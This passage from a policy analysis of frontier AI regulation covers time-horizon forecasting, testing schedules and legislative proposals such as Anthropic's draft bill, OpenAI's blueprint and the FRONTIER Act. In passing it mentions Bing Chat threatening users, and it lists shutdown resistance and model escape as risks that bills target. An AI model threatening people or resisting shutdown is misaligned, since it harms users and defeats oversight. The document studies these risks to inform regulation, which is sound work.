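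Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the wait, counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | Models it comes from | Wait | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Released since 2024 | 259 days | August 2026 |
| 131 days | Released since 2023 | 381 days | December 2026 |
| 207 days | Released 2019 to early 2025 | 602 days | July 2027 |

The dates span eleven months, although they share a starting point and all the measurements come from METR. A recent period shows a change of pace sooner but contains few models. A longer period contains more models, but the forecaster has to assume that the pace of 2019 is still relevant.

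The starting value is also uncertain. METR gave an interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so with the middle doubling time of 131 days, the wait could be 225 to 500 days. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to about a fifth. Lowering the 320 minutes by 20 percent would add about six weeks to the middle forecast. Long tasks are a particular weakness, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's result.

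The regulator would also have had trouble checking the forecast. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. A regulator relying on those tasks in August could not have told whether a model had passed 40 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

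Even a correct forecast of when a model will reach a 40-hour time horizon would not show what that model could do to a hospital. METR (2026) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Each doubling may also represent a different gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons overstate what models manage in real research. An agency worried about Heron would therefore do better to build a separate trend from hacking tasks.

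All of these forecasts assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate, but AI's contribution to research may be changing that rate. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. If the pace doubled, the wait for any given ability would halve. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, but a regulator with a right to inspect company records could.

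### Expert panels and forecasting markets

Someone has to judge which doubling time to use, because a trend line cannot show it. An agency could ask a panel of 30 experts for the probability that a model with a measured 40-hour horizon will be on sale by 1 July 2027. It would specify in advance which measurement settles the question. The panelists would give their probabilities, read one another's reasons and perhaps revise their estimates, and the agency would take the median.

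In a forecasting market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60 percent, and a trader who believes the true chance is 80 percent can expect to profit by buying. Prices adjust quickly to news, but a technical question may attract so few traders that one of them can move the price. Employees of AI companies know the most about unreleased models, but their employers may forbid them to trade.

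With either method, the agency can score the forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. After many questions, the agency can give more weight to the better forecasters, but it may need to decide about Heron long before then.

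Panels can consider evidence that no formula covers, such as a new training method or a chip shortage. But they are not independent of the other methods, because experts look at the same charts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR notes that the trend up to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts only a month old already felt too conservative. If most of the panel started from that trend, asking more people would not have corrected the error.

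### What a regulator could do with a forecast

Legislators could use forecasts to write thresholds that are still useful when a law takes effect. Suppose a bill takes two years to pass and come into force. If the time horizon doubles every 207 days, it will be about 12 times longer by then, and if it doubles every 89 days, it will be nearly 300 times longer. A threshold just above the abilities of today's best model would by then cover ordinary products. Legislators could instead set the threshold at a more advanced ability and decide what must happen when a model reaches it. Favoritism would also be harder, because they would be deciding before anyone knew which company's model would reach the threshold first.

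The agency could also schedule tests by expected progress, as Anthropic used to do for its own models. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company moved in 2024 to a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of improvements to a finished model. Anthropic found that the previous three-month interval pushed staff to run tests often when they should have been improving them.

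Between two tests a model can cross a limit unnoticed, so the agency needs a safety margin. If the horizon grows at a steady rate, the agency should act when a model reaches this level:

action level = limit / 2^(days between tests / doubling time)

With a limit of 40 hours and a test every 90 days, the action level would be about 30 hours at the 207-day doubling time, 25 hours at 131 days and 20 hours at 89 days. If the agency tested more often, it could keep a smaller margin. The formula accounts only for growth, so a careful regulator would leave extra room in case the last test had underestimated the model. Anthropic's policy once had a fixed sixfold buffer. The company dropped it in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence.

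Some safeguards take so long to build that a developer has to begin before any model needs them. Suppose it takes a year to protect a data center against foreign spies, and the law requires this protection for models with a 40-hour horizon. In the forecast that started from Claude Opus 4.5, a developer that began work at once would finish 106 days late on the fastest estimate and 237 days early on the slowest. A regulator that waited for the estimates to converge would lose the lead time that the forecast was meant to provide. It could instead require the slow, inexpensive preparations first, such as design work, and leave the costly ones until the next measurement.

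Finally, a forecast helps the agency decide how many people to hire. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, which involves about 1,000 runs and a human review of suspicious results. It has skipped some major releases because its capacity is limited. If an agency expected 24 models a year and each took a team two weeks, one team would be busy for 48 weeks, with little room for delays or for several applications arriving at once.

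The agency would also have to write new tests early. Having three people attempt each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled work. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours for all their human attempts, and about half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. An agency that started only when Heron's application arrived would not have the tests ready by May.

### Why a review needs less certainty than a refusal

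All of these uses lead to more preparation or testing, and none permanently keeps a product off the market. Some invented figures show why that matters. Suppose a dangerous Heron would do $10 billion more harm than good, a harmless Heron would bring $2 billion in benefits, and testing costs $20 million, including the delay. If the test always detects danger, it is worth running when the chance that Heron is dangerous exceeds 0.2 percent (20 million divided by 10 billion). If officials had to choose between releasing Heron untested and refusing it outright, refusal would be better only if that chance exceeded about 17 percent, the point at which the expected harm outweighs the expected benefits. A forecast of 5 percent, even a rough one, would therefore justify testing Heron but not banning it.

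Testing also produces evidence that can correct the forecast. If officials forbid the training of Heron because they expect it to be dangerous, nobody finds out whether they were right, and the next forecast is no better. An industry-wide trend also describes the leading models at a given date, so it may not apply to the particular model officials refuse to allow, which may be weaker than the leaders or have better safeguards.

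The conclusion depends on how good the test is. If it detected only half of dangerous models and never failed a harmless one, then with the same figures officials would do better to refuse Heron outright once the chance of danger exceeded about 28 percent. With a perfect test, the threshold would be 99 percent. Officials would also have more reason to rely on a forecast if harm could occur before the test, for example if thieves copied the model during training.

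### Forecasting duties that already exist

The European Union already asks developers for forecasts. Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories divide each such risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities.

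For each of these risks, the company has to estimate, as far as it can "reasonably foresee", when it will have a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate is part of the company's safety framework, which the EU's AI Office receives unredacted within five business days of the framework's confirmation.

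Other parts of the Code also require signatories to look ahead. They reassess their frameworks at least once a year, taking into account how they expect to develop and use models over the following 12 months. Before a release, they give the AI Office a general description of how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. Their safety margin must allow for improvements after the test and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. If a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before proceeding. The Code thus ties safeguards to forecasts, but the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, and no license is involved.

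The Code prescribes no forecasting method, but it lets companies draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. METR (2025) has published a template for company frameworks with a section for these estimated timelines. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. A pooled estimate would help a regulator plan and might let each company keep its own schedule from competitors, but it would not show which company was likely to reach a tier first.

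Forecasting in company frameworks mostly consists of early warnings and safety margins. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for early warning evaluations with an alert threshold, intended to flag that a model may reach a critical level of ability before the next round of tests. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, promised forecasts of future risks so that the company would have time to prepare safeguards. The April 2025 version requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model has "Critical" abilities. OpenAI would need to anticipate such a model to have the safeguards ready in time.

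Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, expected progress can count toward a capability threshold for AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. One way to reach the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, or two years of progress in one, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and that further acceleration seems likely. If algorithms and computing power together normally made training nine times more effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9). The company has to compare the new rate both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions.

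Anthropic has revised this definition twice since April and admits that it has been difficult to apply. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold and invited METR to examine the claim. After the investigation, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, in a comment thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Under the policy, Anthropic itself determines whether it has crossed the threshold. If it concludes that it has, and it removes information essential to judging the risk from a risk report on such models, it must obtain an outside review of that report.

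## The case for government power to refuse a release

Supporters of a power to refuse releases want a public authority, rather than the developer, to have the last word when a wrong decision could be catastrophic. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A frontier model could cause harm that nobody can undo or pay for afterwards.
2. Once a company has released a model, it may be unable to recall it.
3. Companies that compete with each other will not reliably hold back a dangerous model.
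4. Therefore a developer should need permission before release, and should have to show that its model is safe enough.

### Harm that money cannot repair

An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams uses company law to defend the premise about irreparable harm. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The article argues that this privilege makes sense only if somebody compensates the people a company harms. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds can do that after an explosion at a chemical plant, but none of them could cover a catastrophe on the scale AI companies themselves warn of. The article concludes that the state has to act beforehand, through licenses, independent tests and legal authority to halt an activity.

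Some invented figures show why the threat of lawsuits might not be enough. Suppose that selling Heron would bring its developer $2 billion in profit and its customers another $2 billion in benefits, but would also create a 1 percent chance of an attack that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, far more than the $4 billion in benefits. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, so lawsuits reduce its expected profit by only $500 million and it would still gain from the release.

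Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) names four risks as severe and difficult to reverse: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Some of these are harder to reverse than others. A virus would keep spreading after the model that helped design it had gone offline. A hospital can often restore its files after a cyberattack, although patients may have died in the meantime. The premise that the harm is difficult to reverse is therefore strongest for biological weapons, while hacking is the danger that current models have shown most clearly.

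Critics attack this premise by asking how likely such harm is. If a mere possibility were enough, officials could refuse almost any powerful technology.

### Waiting for evidence

In 2024, Rep. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote a passage from their letter alongside the 1965 congressional testimony of a cancer doctor who wanted no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands for evidence to delay regulation until long after it was needed.

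The similar wording doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong, since people with honest doubts also ask for evidence. Casper and colleagues' stronger point is that companies control the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers in their products, because the documents may later turn up in court. A government that waits for evidence may therefore be waiting for documents that companies have good reason not to produce.

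A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those successes.

However, Casper and colleagues do not use these arguments to defend a power to refuse. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence with little downside. They recommend 15 measures, including registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports,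 but not licensing. Refusing to let Heron go on sale would be a substantive decision, so their argument supports a veto much less strongly than it supports making the developer register and assess the model now.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, took a similar route. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls fearing in 2023 and 2024 that rules written in advance would miss the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this problem with its own voluntary policy. He writes that a company given a fixed list of requirements is very likely to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that matter little, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the resulting evidence to show legislators what to target.

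Amodei now considers disclosure insufficient, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as his essay, reports that the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He proposes rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which a qualified third party would have to test models and the government could have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed". He also expects that later systems may need stricter rules, as weaponizable nuclear material does. He would apply the same power to cybersecurity, where the danger is already visible, and to biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. For biological weapons and loss of control, he says only that serious risks may follow soon.

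### Recall and competition

The premise that a released model cannot be recalled is true of open-weight models. It is less convincing for models sold through an API, because the company can switch them off. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. People who prefer to release models quickly and monitor them closely dispute this premise.

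Supporters can reply that withdrawing a model does not undo what people have learned from it. A criminal who used Heron to find a flaw in a hospital's software still knows about the flaw. Copies of the model may also exist. Anthropic's framework warns of theft and of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Refusing a release makes distillation harder because fewer people can query the model. It does not protect the model file on the developer's computers from theft, so the framework also asks for security rules covering the whole of development.

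Competition could push companies into early releases even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Suppose Heron's developer wants another three months of testing while a rival prepares to release a similar model. The developer would lose customers by waiting, and the rival has the same worry. Each might accept a delay if the other had to delay too, and a law can require both to do so. The Common Dreams article calls this a standard collective-action problem. It adds that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. The non-cancellable part averages roughly $41 billion a year, which the company would owe whether or not its next model was safe to sell.

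Amodei's own conduct fits the premise. CNA reports that in September he called on the whole industry to slow down, and a company that could easily slow down alone would have less need to ask its rivals to join it. Some critics of the premise think that reputation and the fear of lawsuits keep developers careful. Others object that an American license would delay American developers but not necessarily foreign ones.

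### Who has to prove what

The three premises, if true, establish that somebody other than the developer should be able to stop a release, but not that a model should stay off the market while the evidence is unclear. Supporters need further reasons for that. One is that the developer knows most about the model and earns the money from it, while people who never agreed to the risk would bear much of the harm. Another is precedent. The Common Dreams article points out that Congress opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954 only under federal license. The article also claims that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them, but it gives no figures on what licensing cost them.

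The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that officials can tell dangerous models from harmless ones well enough to improve on the developer's decision. Critics who cite unreliable tests, slow agencies and political favoritism are disputing this assumption. Someone can accept all three premises and still want the government to prove its case in court before stopping a release, and Anthropic has proposed something close to that.

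### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

The framework would apply to companies that develop models above 10^25 FLOP if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. Heron, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the compute threshold, so whether the framework applied to its developer would depend on the developer's AI revenue and research budget. Within six months of the law's enactment, a covered company would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator, which could not have a financial interest in the company. The evaluator would receive access to the company's most capable models and the unredacted risk report, and would publish its own view of the risk.

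A government agency could intervene if the company had not completed the required reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, too close to the company, or short of time or access. It could also intervene if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the company or forbid it to release further models until the company had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

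Anthropic presents these powers as options and lists possible limits on them, such as requiring the agency to go through a court. Under another limit, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. If government testers discovered that Heron can disable hospital networks, and the developer's evaluator had missed it, the agency could not stop Heron unless it also found one of the listed violations, such as the evaluator having too little time. This would protect companies from officials who exaggerate a risk to punish them. It would also make public safety depend on independent evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that no mature system of them exists yet.

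Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests a stricter system, in which models need approval before use. The framework doesn't require this approval, so Heron's developer could release the model before dealing with the agency.

The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to congressional offices, which Politico reported on 16 October, is narrower still. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These grounds do not include automated research, one of the four risks in the framework. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have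 to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Only the department could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

It might be hard to stop Heron on these terms. If experts expected criminals to use it for 600 separate attacks costing $2 million each, the total damage would be $1.2 billion, but the department would have to persuade the judge to treat the attacks as a single risk. If the experts expected one enormous attack in two years' time, the judge might not consider it near-term. The department would normally carry the burden of proof because it is requesting the order, whereas under a license the developer carries it. According to Baker Botts, no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The test concerns future harm, so the department could still meet it, but the judge would have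 no comparable case to go by.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau imposed the June suspension that affected Anthropic, with no judge involved. The company replied that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", according to S&P Global.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, told critics that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept.

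### How far other proposals go

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require a developer to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over materials on request, including the model's code, training data and parameters. A developer that complied could lawfully release a model that had failed every test, so the bill would not create a true license. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill's text contains no such criteria.

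This bill would not cover Heron, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. A developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, which is nearly three quarters of daily revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, but less than 1 percent for one that brings in $50 billion. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements that the test results supported. Casper and colleagues also favor having the government gather evidence before it decides whether to restrict releases.

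Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (a Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a stronger bill in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. According to Semafor, Cruz said the bill aimed to address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". That scope would leave out the hacking that worries Amodei. Cruz has also blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board with 45-day access to models.

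Rep. Jayapal's outline places the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate in isolated government facilities that high-risk systems are safe before releasing them. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown after release, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Much of the outline has little to do with catastrophe, and a legislator worried only about biological weapons would have no reason to support those parts. Companies would have to recognize unions, stay out of search and social media, and choose between owning AI systems and owning the infrastructure that runs them. Broadband Breakfast notes that the outline never defines "AI company".

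The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without authorization and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover models already in use, since METR has found that AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.

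| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Model above 10^25 FLOP from a company above the revenue or spending threshold | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Fast judicial review |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The same risk, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | A judge decides from the start |
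| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Release of a model above 10^26 operations | The Energy Department runs the tests; nobody rules on the results | Participation in testing, with no pass mark | None in the text |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | The government, with powers still under discussion | Judged unsafe | Federal court |
| Jayapal's outline (October 2026) | Operating as an AI company; releasing a high-risk system | Congress or a new authority for charters; federal officials for releases | Developer demonstrates safety | None reported |
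| Sanders-Casar bill (September 2026) | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Congress, through the ban itself, until an agency exists | Ban on release and pause in development | None reported |

Of these six, only Jayapal's outline both requires permission before release and puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Common Dreams article proposes more demanding financial requirements than any of them. Developers would need insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the plausible harm, and officials could pause training regardless of a developer's computing contracts.

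### The charge of self-interest

When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The worry about dominance makes economic sense, because a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for evaluators, lawyers and security staff, and a smaller challenger might not be able to.

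Anthropic answers this charge mainly through the thresholds. A start-up with $400 million in AI revenue and $800 million in research spending would be exempt, even if its model matched Anthropic's. Under the framework, an agency should also hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. These provisions weaken the charge but don't remove it, because a challenger that grew past a threshold would face rules and tests that the established companies had helped to shape.

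In his essay, Amodei argues that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and he rejects the view, popular in the industry, that AI has an image problem which better marketing would solve. He considers it his duty to be open about those risks. He may well be sincere, but a warning about a powerful product can both inform the public and impress customers.

Others complain, conversely, that the draft bill would ask too little of Anthropic. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the company would be subject to the bill it wrote, and that the bill's thresholds are high. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.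 The draft falls short of those measures. Cimino said the company would revise the language to give states a larger role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators. He also said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't constrain regulation.

The framework's thresholds spare smaller rivals, so they are weaker evidence of self-interest than the high trigger and the override of state laws. Neither the trigger nor the override is relevant to whether AI could do irreversible harm. The Common Dreams article relies on the same argument about irreversible harm to demand a delay to Anthropic's planned sale of shares, which could raise more than $100 billion, until Congress creates a licensing system.

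## The case for mandatory testing without a veto

Some people want the government to examine frontier models before release but not to decide which ones are released. They would require developers to submit their most capable models for testing, publish the findings and follow rules written in advance. The developer would then decide whether to release the model and be accountable for that decision. Supporters argue mainly that tests are too immature to determine whether a model can be released, and that officials could abuse a veto.

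The first reason is weaker than it looks, because an unreliable test can justify a veto if enough models are dangerous. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but also fails 10 percent of harmless ones. As in the earlier example, a dangerous model does $10 billion more harm than good, and a harmless one brings $2 billion in benefits. If 1 percent of models are dangerous, then out of 1,000 models, 8 dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones would fail. Refusing them all would avoid $80 billion of harm but give up $198 billion of benefits. If 5 percent are dangerous, 40 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones would fail, and refusing them would avoid $400 billion of harm but give up $190 billion of benefits. Nobody knows what percentage of models are dangerous. Mandatory testing without a veto would help to establish it, though developers might release some dangerous models in the meantime.

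The second reason would hold even if the tests were good. An official who can delay a product worth billions can ask for something in return for approval, such as a cheaper government contract or silence about an unpopular policy. An agency that can only publish findings has less to bargain with, and outside experts can check what it publishes.

### If-then commitments and evidence

If officials don't judge each release, developers need another rule for when to hold back. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described one approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits in advance that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release, or even development, until certain safeguards are in place. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of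 mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure customers could not easily get such help from it.

For Heron, the condition might be that the model finds unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. The developer could then sell it only to vetted security firms. People who disagree about how soon a model will have this ability can still agree on what should happen when one does. The developer also bears the burden of the safeguard only if the danger appears.

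The commitment depends on a test that can show whether the condition is met, and on an honest tester. If Heron's developer runs the test itself, it has a reason to stop testing once it gets a convenient result. A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive. Supporters of mandatory testing would have outsiders run the tests and make the commitment legally binding.

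In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), an article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argue that evidence should guide policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. This is another reason to begin by gathering information. They recommend incentives for testing models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. An incentive is milder than a requirement, so the article supports the reasoning behind mandatory testing more than it supports any particular bill.

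### The voluntary accord and the state laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the purely voluntary form of this position. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it, so a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

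Three states have gone further and made disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the time it releases a new model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

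None of these laws lets officials refuse or postpone a release because of what a model can do. New York's legislature first passed a version that prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the prohibition. A developer could therefore publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model the same day. The states could punish the developer for a false report or for breaking its own framework, but not for taking the risk.

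### OpenAI's blueprint

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed adding a compulsory government test to the state requirements. Congress would first give CAISI money, staff, legal authority and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. The president's June order (Executive Order 14409) left such testing voluntary.

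CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. It would recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, for example because it was understaffed, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that several kinds of expert should examine models, rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper".

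*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that the requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI can finish testing by the deadline. The requirement would therefore be weakest when the most new models were arriving. The blueprint doesn't specify the deadline, but suppose it is 45 days and CAISI has three teams that each need 30 days per model. If six companies submitted models on the same day, CAISI would finish three on day 30 and the other three on day 60. The last three companies could release their models on day 45, when CAISI had only half tested them.

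Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, 15 more days would be enough to test all six models, but would delay three companies by two weeks. The extension would need a firm limit, because an agency that could keep extending its own deadline would have a veto in practice.

OpenAI has a partial answer, since its blueprint would introduce the requirement only after CAISI had built up its capacity. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from putting unevaluated frontier models on government systems, so a company that released a model untested would lose those agencies as customers for it. That would matter more to a company with large government contracts than to one that sells mainly to consumers.

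The order in which Congress acts also matters. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks once the national framework is in place. Khan warns that Congress can override state laws with a single sentence of legislation, while test methods and qualified assessors will take years to develop. If the override came first, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones worked. Khan also points out that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies whose models it tests. Whoever designs a test of dangerous ability largely determines which models count as dangerous, even if the statute is neutral.

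### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most developed bill of this kind. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Its duties increase with the developer's size.

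| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
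| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed organization to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would therefore have to submit just the report and the incident notices, however capable its model was.

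Heron, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would not be covered by the bill. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, and to account for better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. If models like Heron turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

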